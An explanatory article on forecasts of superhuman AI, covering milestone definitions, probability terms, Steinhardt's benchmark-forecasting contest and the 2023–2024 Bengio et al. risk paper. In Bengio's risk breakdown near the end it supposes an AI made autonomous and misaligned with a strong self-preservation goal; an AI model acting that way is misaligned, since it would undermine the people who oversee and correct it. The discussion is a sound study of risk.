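# Forecasts of rapid AI progress and the case for superhuman AI within the decade

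## What is being predicted and how such forecasts are made

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability, and how quickly it will move from one level to the next. They call the estimated dates "timelines". The level that attracts the most attention is broadly superhuman AI, meaning AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some writers call this superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system roughly as capable as people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary so much that a predicted date for AGI means little without a stated definition.

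The forecasts come from AI researchers, AI companies, independent research groups and public forecasting sites. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, found that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates over about five years. Markets and models still centred on the 2030s, while the median answer in the survey it relied on was in the late 2040s. Differing definitions explain part of the spread, but forecasters disagree even when they share definitions and information. Sarma and colleagues note that people who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

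### The milestones, from narrow to broad

The narrowest of the common milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition comes from the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of a series of forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a research group that specialises in forecasting. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more precise test for use in calculations. With 5% of a present-day AI company's computing power and no human coders, the AI must do the company's coding as fast as its human coders would without AI.

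Besides coding, AI research involves choosing experiments and learning from the results, a skill that researchers call research taste. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has this skill too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define the milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This definition only requires AI to match the productivity of top researchers. The AI Futures Project's earlier *Takeoff Forecast* required an AI that did the best researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. SAR dates from early 2025 and late 2026 therefore refer to somewhat different systems.

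High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, according to the main survey of AI researchers, as quoted in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is the AI Futures Project's term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it the closest of these milestones to broadly superhuman AI. As a working test, an AI given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must be able to automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time. Neither milestone is strictly more demanding than the other, because HLMI includes physical work, which TED-AI leaves out, but TED-AI is measured against top experts rather than human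 workers.

Full automation of labour, the broadest milestone, arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, but the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines it only by what machines could do. The researchers surveyed gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, although on that definition full automation ought to follow HLMI closely, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

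That gap is hard to defend, but forecasts for two different milestones can be far apart and still be consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an example. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer gave even odds by 2030. The same panel's median for AGI was 2050. The institute defined AGI as outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The two dates are compatible because programming is only one kind of work, and a computer can check much of it by running the code, while the AGI question also covers law, management, teaching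 and every other desk profession, including the parts of those jobs that nobody has written down.

Forecasters also predict dates for things other than AI abilities. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between the arrival of a capable system, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

"Within the decade" also causes confusion, because it can mean before 2030 or within ten years of the forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, predicted enormous effects "over the next decade". They wrote in April 2025, so their decade runs to 2035. In January 2026 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by the start of 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines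 forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. That date is within ten years of his forecast but five years after the end of the 2020s.

### Dates as probabilities

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many possible dates and may reserve some for "never". Adding up the probability from today to a given year gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the date at which this total reaches 50%, and the 10th percentile is the date at which it reaches 10%.

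Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median, while the 10th is only five years before it. This skew is usual because a milestone can't arrive before the forecast is made, but many things could delay it. The dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles form an 80% credible interval, which means the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the true date falls within it. A 90% credible interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so Lifland's would start before mid-2027 and end after 2085.

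A good forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the true answer about nine times in ten over many questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no set of resolved predictions to check in this way.

Conditions attached to a forecast also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. For one person who held exactly these numbers, the overall chance of AGI would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The panel's conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that person would give AGI even odds of arriving by the late 2050s.

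The most likely year, or mode, is the year with the highest probability. In a forecast with a long tail of later years, it usually comes before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 5% to 2031, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, although the forecaster thinks it 85% likely that the event will not happen that year, and the median is the end of 2031.

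*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast to be misread because its most likely year differed from its authors' medians. When it appeared, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, while Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The title used the earlier date, and the authors later conceded that they had not reported their medians very prominently. After the AI Futures Project released its new model, articles in the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with the new model's output under median settings. They also attributed the figures on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the default display used Lifland's settings. The group published its correction in response. Kokotajlo's median did move later between April 2025 and January 2026, from 2028 to December 2030, but counting from 2027 adds a year to the delay.

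A forecast can also change while its median stays the same. In December 2025 Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

### Experts, trends and causal models

Four measures recur in these forecasts. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Kokotajlo and colleagues put it at about 3 × 10²³ for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, nearly 70 times as many. Effective compute multiplies training compute by the gain from better algorithms, so a method that reaches the same result with half the operations doubles the effective compute of the same hardware. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes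 a skilled person.

The oldest approach is to ask experts. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the source of the HLMI definition, half the respondents receive three future years and give probabilities, and the other half receive three probabilities and give years. Adamczewski shows that the two halves gave different answers in the 2023 round, although they should have agreed. The median respondent asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave it only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The organisers then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves, which involves further choices. Adamczewski therefore advises quoting two points on the curve rather than a single median year. The AI Futures Project takes the size of the wording effect as a sign that most experts have not thought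 much about the question. Other exercises survey superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on general subjects, or combine the predictions of all participants in a public forecasting site or market.

Extrapolation extends a measured trend to a threshold. The AI Futures Project gives a simple example using revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. Six more years of such growth would multiply it about 5,000 times, to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group concedes that this is a very strong assumption, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. It prefers to extrapolate the time horizon on coding tasks, as estimated by the research organisation METR. The threshold for this trend is as uncertain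 as its growth rate. Kokotajlo wondered whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one month or 100 years at 80% success. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, a little over ten doublings. At a recent pace of about four months per doubling, choosing one rather than the other shifts the forecast by almost three and a half years.

A causal model represents what drives the trend. In the *AI Futures Model*, effective compute grows with hardware and with research on algorithms, and that research depends on human labour, AI labour and computing power for experiments. Progress speeds up as better AI adds to the research effort and slows down as new ideas get harder to find. The forecasters do not know how strong each effect is, so they run the model many times with different plausible values to get a distribution of dates. They can also change one assumption and see how the forecast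 changes, which they cannot do with a survey or a straight line. However, many of the values are guesses, and the structure itself can be wrong. With median settings, the group's April 2025 model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a more demanding version of the Automated Coder, and its replacement gave December 2031. The group attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect from AI's help with research before that milestone. Part of the change corrected an error in the old model, which had assumed that software progress does not get harder as it goes on.

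In practice, forecasters mix these approaches. The *AI Futures Model* uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Lifland then used his own judgement to move the model's median from late 2030 to the published date of mid-2032, to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

### Where forecasters part

By late 2026 opinion had divided into three broad camps. The first expects broadly superhuman AI by about 2030. It includes Lifland and colleagues, who in November 2026 forecast a SAR in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The second, which includes the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, expects it around the middle of the century. The third expects it much later or doubts that present methods will lead there at all. Even Kokotajlo,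 whose forecasts are among the earlier ones, thinks two of the suspected gaps in those methods are plausible, namely that today's systems do not keep learning as they work and that they need far more data than people do.

These camps are divided mainly by four questions. The first is how to read the record of past forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that nearly all forecasters had been too slow over the previous 18 months, but whether that error tells us anything about more distant dates is open to dispute. The second is what test scores mean. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark results and still differ by decades on HLMI, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* observes of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.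 Erdil regards benchmarks as a much weaker guide to general ability than Lifland does. The third is whether chips, electricity, data and investment can keep growing as they have. The fourth is whether AI that does AI research will make progress self-reinforcing, or whether the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limited supply of computing power for experiments will offset the gain.

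## Steinhardt's 2022 essay: AI progress faster than forecasters expected

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast progress in AI. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probability estimates, and 60 to 70 people took part. They predicted the highest score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four dates. In July 2022 Steinhardt wrote an essay comparing the forecasts for the first date with the results. AI had improved much faster at mathematics and specialist knowledge than the forecasters expected, and Steinhardt argued that most researchers would have been even further off.

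### Four benchmarks, one year

MATH, which Steinhardt's group helped to build, consists of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. A typical problem asks how many different pairs of marbles a person could draw from a bag holding one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is seven. The AI has to produce the answer rather than choose it from a list. Clark (2021) introduced MATH in issue 240 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, as a benchmark that "your puny models can't solve", in an area where making models larger does not help by itself.

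MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) contains multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. A law question might describe a broken contract and ask which of four remedies the buyer can claim. Random guessing scores about 25%.

The other two benchmarks test vision. In Something Something v2, an AI watches a short video of someone handling everyday objects and has to pick the right description, such as "pushing something from left to right". CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, including cats and trucks. In the adversarial version, an attacker changes each picture too slightly for a person to notice, trying to make the AI mislabel it, for example by mistaking a cat for a truck. The score is the share of pictures that the AI still labels correctly.

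| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result in June 2022 | Result against the forecasters' 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | above |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% | above |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | – | 70.4% | 66.6% | inside |
| Something Something v2 | – | 73.0% | 75.3% | inside |

The 2021 figure for MMLU comes from *Language models surprised us* (Planned Obsolescence, 2023) and is GPT-3's score after seeing only a few examples. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) also lists 53.9% for a version of GPT-3 with extra training. The forecasters expected a gain of only about three points over that score in a year.

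The results on both language benchmarks fell in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. For MATH, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass even 20%. Two or more results would have fallen outside the 90% intervals only about 5% of the time if the four questions had been independent and the intervals well calibrated.

Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark to fall short of the forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that abilities were advancing quickly while safety properties such as robustness advanced slowly. The shortfall was under four points and within the forecasters' interval, so it is weak evidence for a general pattern.

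### Would researchers have done better?

Steinhardt then argued that the typical machine learning researcher would probably have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters. Researchers had not registered predictions, so he started from his own reaction to the contest in 2021. The forecasters had expected scores on MATH of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had found this startlingly fast, and had doubted that his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. He also believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did, and some of his students thought the difference was large.

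He added that when his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do. Clark's newsletter shows that this view was not unusual. MATH's creators had also written that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Researchers therefore probably expected slow progress, but one person's forecast and a few remarks cannot show how a typical researcher would have scored.

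The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, because they shared the prize pool and the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question. To address this possibility, Steinhardt cited two forecasts from people who had put in more effort or had stronger incentives.

One came from Eli Lifland, who had published his predictions in 2021. He had expected slower progress on MATH than the other forecasters did, so the result fell even further outside his range. The other came from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, which Steinhardt had paid about $2,500. The 50.3% reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for the best MATH score in 2026, so the group had given only about a one-in-four chance that AI would do better four years later. Poor incentives therefore cannot explain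 most of the error on MATH.

### How much rested on one paper

The MATH result came from a single system, Google's language model Minerva. Steinhardt noted that Google released the result on the day the forecasts closed, though Planned Obsolescence dates the paper to June 29, one day earlier. The best published score before Minerva was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentioned an unpublished result of around 20%. If Google had released the result two days later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high.

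The size of the error in June 2022 was therefore partly luck, but a later release would have just moved the error to the next deadline. The original forecast for June 2023 was 21%, and the actual score was 69.6%. AI had reached, about three years early, the level that the forecasters expected in 2025.

Minerva's design also helps explain why so few people saw the result coming. Google's researchers started with an existing large language model and trained it further on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics, which earlier data collections had often filtered out. They prompted it to write out its reasoning before answering. They also had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer, which alone added almost 17 percentage points, while making the model nearly nine times larger added about seven. MATH's creators were right that size alone would not be enough,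 but other researchers found the missing methods within eighteen months of the benchmark's release.

In making his forecasts for 2023, Steinhardt looked at earlier benchmarks and found that scores often jumped like this early on, then usually rose more slowly. A forecaster who had started from that history would have considered a sudden rise on MATH more likely, since few people had yet tried seriously to improve on the first scores.

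Hypermind's software also limited how widely participants could spread their probabilities, which made the forecasts narrower than some of them wanted. Lifland thought there was about a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the limit. For MATH, he was 90% confident that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

The two large errors were not independent either. MATH and MMLU both measure language models, and both had the same lead author, graduate student Dan Hendrycks. A general advance in language models would raise both scores. The errors show that forecasters badly underestimated one fast-moving technology over one year, which is less than two separate failures would show.

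### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, after a one-hour exercise with his research group. MATH scores had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, and another year at that rate would have taken them to 85%. He assumed progress would slow to 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. He also got 71% by listing possible improvements to Minerva and adding up their likely effects. He allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. He then raised his median to 73%, partly because participants on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected 74%.

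DeepMind's Chinchilla held the MMLU record of 67.5%, but Steinhardt noticed that Minerva did much better on the science and mathematics questions, which made up a third of the subjects. Using the better model for each part would already have given about 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was only 72.5%, which he thought was too low.

| Forecasts for June 2023 | MATH, median | MMLU, median |
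|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, as of July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus, as of July 2022 | 74% | close to 82% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Actual result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

*AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecast for MATH held up well, but the MMLU result was again far outside its distribution, even though its forecasters had an extra month and could read his published reasoning.

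Steinhardt predicted the score on MATH more accurately than he explained the gain. The record came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with extra training on mathematics. He roughly estimated that training the model on step-by-step solutions added about 8 points and the larger model added 5. He had expected most of the sources of improvement, but forgot that newer models would also learn from more data.

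The same GPT-4 paper described a better way of choosing among the model's answers, which added about 10 points, but Steinhardt excluded that result because the system used training data that the contest's rules did not allow. He was both a forecaster and the judge, which he admitted was not ideal.

The follow-up also covered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions in 2022 about AI and several global threats. The score forecasts were for 2024, so Steinhardt could not yet grade them fully. The AI experts' median for MATH was 80%, close to his own 80.7%. The superforecasters started much lower, with a 95th percentile of only 55%, and raised their forecasts after Minerva appeared.

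As a provisional test, he used the Metaculus forecasts of August 2023, which had medians of 88.9% for MATH and 90.2% for MMLU. These forecasts put the chance that the 2024 score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile at 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. If the two groups' forecasts had been well calibrated, each chance would have been about 5%, so the Metaculus forecasts implied that both groups were too cautious, especially the superforecasters.

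The final results agreed with this ranking. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts had assigned the actual results on MATH and MMLU probabilities of 21.4% and 25%, respectively, while superforecasters had assigned them 9.3% and 7.2%.

The experts did better than the generalists, although Steinhardt had expected the opposite in 2022. He suggested that his earlier impression came from casual conversations, and that researchers do better when they write down probabilities and have some incentive to be right. Those who choose to register forecasts may also be better forecasters than their colleagues. The experts also had an advantage over the 2021 forecasters, because many of them had seen the Minerva result and knew how wrong the previous year's predictions had been, so their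 success does not show that researchers would have predicted Minerva.

In 2022, Metaculus forecasters expected MATH scores of 83% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. These forecasts looked bold at the time but turned out slightly low, as OpenAI's o1 model reached about 95% in September 2024.

### What will GPT-2030 look like?

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (June 2023), Steinhardt extended the method to the end of the decade. He argued that people usually predict technology by looking at today's systems and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable, and that this makes their forecasts too low in a fast-moving field. He proposed instead measuring the past rate of progress, projecting it forward, and then considering what might speed it up or slow it down. He applied this to "GPT2030", his name for a typical large language model of 2030.

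He extrapolated from benchmarks and Metaculus forecasts, and expected GPT2030 to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics but worse than people at some other tasks. In his most precise prediction, he gave even odds that the system would prove more of five randomly chosen theorems from a combinatorics journal than the median member of a university mathematics department, and prove them faster than is typical there.

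He compared the rate at which models write with an estimate of human thinking speed, 380 words a minute. GPT-4 wrote about 370 words a minute in April 2023. He expected models to be about five times as fast as people in 2030, with a middle range from half human speed to 20 times human speed. A company could make a model faster still by dividing each calculation among more chips. In his analysis, this could raise a model from five to 125 times human speed, but it would cut the same hardware's total output by four-fifths.

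His estimate of the number of copies starts from the amount of computation used in training. A company with enough computing power to train a model can also run many copies of it. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹. The computation used in training could therefore process about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. At the human rate of about 500 tokens a minute, that is roughly 3,400 years of thought.

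Steinhardt expected the largest training runs of 2030 to use about 10²⁸ operations, some 33,000 times as many as GPT-3's. Under the scaling rule he used, the most efficient model size grows with the square root of training compute. Each token therefore takes about 180 times as much compute, and the compute used for training could produce about 180 times as many tokens. This raises the figure from 3,400 years to about 620,000. GPT-3 was also four times larger than was efficient for its training compute, and correcting for this gives about 2.5 million years. He reduced the figure to 1.8 million to allow for a shortage of training text, with a range from 0.4 to 10 million. Multiplying the factors he states gives closer to 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with the range.

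Steinhardt concluded that a company could run 1.8 million copies of a model at five times human speed, so that each did a year's work in 2.4 months. This requires enough chips to do all of the model's training computation in 2.4 months. Elsewhere in the essay he allowed up to 1.2 years for training, and chips that took that long to train the model would also need about 1.2 years to do the work. Copies can also share what they learn, and he estimated that a million of them learning at human speed would gain about 2,500 years of experience in a day.

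Steinhardt expected limited autonomy to make this labour less useful. He guessed that GPT2030 could work for the equivalent of several human days before a person had to correct or restart it. He thought it would most affect work that needs few slow experiments and can either be split into reliable steps or checked automatically. He therefore expected mathematics research to change more than most fields.

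By late 2026 several of these predictions looked cautious. Metaculus's median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had been 2028, but AI reached that standard in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. *Hurtling through 2026*, on Planned Obsolescence, reports its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months AI had proved dozens of specialised theorems and the author thought the prediction had failed, though on closer inspection this was less clear.

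The forecast about autonomy was also too low for work that a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon on such software engineering (SWE) tasks was about 20 times longer than on METR's standard set. Its author had expected a factor of about four. A gap that large supports Steinhardt's view that AI would be most useful where feedback was automatic. His figures for speed and copies are predictions for 2030, so they remain unresolved, as does his forecast of a 40% chance that a general-purpose model would be able to assemble a scale-model Ferrari by then.

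AI improved more slowly at forecasting than on MATH. Steinhardt ended his 2022 essay by wondering whether AI could improve at predicting events as fast as it had at mathematics. AI was then far worse than human forecasters, and it took about four years to catch up with the best of them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026).

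### From benchmark surprises to superhuman AI

The MATH result is a good reason to widen forecasts and move some probability to earlier dates. In 2021 forecasters saw a score of 7% and gave almost no probability to reaching 50% within a year. People rely on the same kind of judgement when they call an ability distant mainly because today's systems are bad at it.

This evidence does much less to settle whether broadly superhuman AI will arrive around 2030 or around 2050. A result favours one view over another only if the people holding those views expected different results, and people who expected AGI early did not necessarily predict Minerva's performance. Lifland is now among those who expect superhuman AI soonest, yet in 2021 he predicted slower progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters did. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between XPT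 participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions and their views on existential risk. Those questions also covered climate and weapons, and a person's view of existential risk is different from a date for superhuman AI, but the finding gives no support to the idea that the best short-run forecasters share one view of the long run.

Other AI forecasts missed by much less. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions an earlier review of 64 resolved AI questions that found only weak evidence of bias, and most of the median forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI checked were close to the results.

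MATH was also unusually well suited to fast progress, because each problem has a definite answer that researchers can check immediately. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* argues that other fields will lag behind mathematics to the extent that good work in them is hard to verify. Where feedback is slow and expensive, companies may need years to build ways of collecting it, and the essay considers a delay of two to five years or more quite plausible. Rapid progress in mathematics suggests that broadly superhuman AI is fairly near if the delay is only that long, but it is also compatible with a much later date if management, law or experimental science need something that present methods cannot learn.

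## The 2023 paper by Bengio and colleagues

In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* argued that governments and companies should prepare for AI that outperforms people, but did not say when to expect it. The short paper drew on broader trends than the few test scores Steinhardt had used. Most of its 24 authors were academic researchers, and the first two listed were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. The other authors included the computer scientists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

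The journal *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, on 20 May 2024, with the computer scientist Trevor Darrell as a 25th author. An international AI safety summit opened in Seoul the next day.

### What changed between the versions

| Subject | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of fast progress | What AI could do in 2019 and in 2023 | Yearly growth in investment, chip performance and algorithms |
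| Money for training | Enough to scale the latest training runs by 100 to 1,000 times "soon" | The same range, without "soon" |
| AI that helps build AI | Programming and data collection | Programming, data collection and chip design |
| When AI may outperform people in many critical domains | "within this decade or the next" | "within the current decade or the next" |
| Cost of preparing too early | Not discussed | Far lower than the cost of being unprepared |

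In both versions the period runs to about the end of 2039, but the language around it is more cautious in the *Science* version, which introduces the timing sentence by admitting that nobody knows for certain how AI will develop. The 2023 claim that advanced autonomous systems "will pose" unprecedented problems of control became, in 2024, a claim that AI "may soon pose" them.

The prediction in both versions could also come true without broadly superhuman AI, because a system could outperform people "across many critical domains" and still be worse than the best experts in others.

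### The argument for fast progress

The October 2023 text makes its case in a few paragraphs, which come down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI has improved quickly. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten, and four years later AI systems could write software, generate photorealistic scenes and help steer robots.
2. There is no fundamental reason for progress to slow or stop at the human level. AI has already passed it in strategy games and in predicting how proteins fold.
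3. AI has advantages over people. It can work faster, absorb more knowledge, exchange information at a far higher rate and run in millions of copies.
4. Technology companies have enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger.
5. AI already helps to build better AI, by assisting with programming and data collection.

Bengio and colleagues therefore conclude that people must take seriously the possibility that general AI systems will outperform humans in many critical domains within this decade or the next.

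Three of these premises concern speed: recent progress, investment and AI's help with research. The other two matter mainly because they remove a reason to expect progress to level off. If human ability were a natural limit, more money would buy less and less improvement as AI approached it. Game-playing and protein-folding programs show that no such limit applies in those fields, but each was built for a narrow task, so they provide little evidence about how soon one system could surpass people across many fields.

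Like Steinhardt, Bengio argues that AI systems can share what they learn. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he wrote a few months before the paper, he notes that computers learning in parallel can exchange trillions of parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned, while people pass on a few bits per second through language.

In the *Science* version, Bengio and colleagues report that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, that chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and that training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. They do not combine or extrapolate these rates, but a rough calculation shows effective compute growing about tenfold a year (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5). If investment kept tripling from late 2023, it would reach 100 times its starting level in a little over four years (early 2028) and 1,000 times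 in a little over six (early 2030), which is why their range includes the current decade.

However, the October text's only reference for the claim about money is Alphabet's annual report for 2022. A company's cash shows that it could pay for a much larger training run, but not that enough chips, electricity and data will be available, or that the company will think the result worth the price.

The claim that AI speeds up its own development was also modest in 2023. The cited examples are tools that help human programmers, and neither version of the paper estimates how much they speed up research. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay from July 2024, Bengio describes a much stronger effect once an AI matches the best human AI researchers. Its developer could run hundreds of thousands of copies continuously, and he thought AI might then go from human-level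 to superhuman in only months. On this view, the date of broadly superhuman AI depends heavily on when AI masters AI research.

Bengio and his colleagues also conceded that deep learning systems "still lack important capabilities" and that they did not know how long these would take to develop. Bengio was more specific in his essay, where he agreed that the chatbots of 2024 reasoned and planned less well than people, and suggested that the missing breakthrough would combine GPT-4's knowledge and command of language with the planning ability of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In mathematics at least, AI closed the gap in reasoning quickly, as its Olympiad result in July 2025 showed.

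### A possibility and not a date

Neither version gives a probability or a median year. Someone whose median is 2029 could sign the paper, and so could someone whose median is 2050 but who thinks AI has a 25% chance of reaching the described level by 2039. Counting all 25 authors as forecasting superhuman AI by 2030 would therefore be a mistake.

Bengio's personal forecast in the FAQ was a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, which he defined as AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. Counting from mid-2023, that is 2028 to 2043. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, his range had been 20 to 100 years. He thus considered it very unlikely that superhuman AI would take until the middle of the century, but the paper he signed that autumn does not rule this out.

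A claim that something is possible is easier to defend than a predicted date, but less informative. A 2% chance and a 40% chance might both deserve to be taken seriously, but would justify very different amounts of spending. No outcome before 2040 could prove the claim wrong, and even a long delay would not show that there had been no real chance in 2023.

The authors' case for acting early depends on how long preparation takes, so it does not require a predicted date for superhuman AI. They note that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and warn that for AI "decades could be too long". In his 2024 essay, Bengio adds that laws, regulators and treaties take many years to set up, if not decades. Suppose that adequate safeguards take ten years to build and that there is a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI within ten years. A government would probably have more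 than ten years to prepare, but if it waited until the danger looked likely, it would be too late in the one-in-five case.

Bengio's FAQ shows how an uncertain date enters an estimate of risk. He asks experts for four probabilities, assuming that regulation does not change:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
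- C: if so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: existing defences will prevent a catastrophe even then.

The overall risk is approximately P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. With illustrative values of 50% for A, 20% each for B and C, and 50% for D, the risk is 9%. A sceptic who lowers only A, to 10%, gets 1.8%. Longer timelines lower A and reduce the ten-year risk in proportion, but not to zero. Bengio has said that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction would be unacceptable, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*.

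One objection to early preparation is that nobody can write good rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet. The FAQ compares this to writing airline safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio replies that language models already give a fair idea of what more advanced systems may look like, and that some measures don't depend on the details. Governments regulate dangerous biological agents, for instance, without knowing exactly which pathogens will appear.

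Bengio and colleagues ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They want governments to monitor the most powerful systems, hold developers liable for foreseeable harm, and be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable AI. The *Science* version adds that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable, and that strict requirements should take effect automatically when AI reaches set levels of ability.

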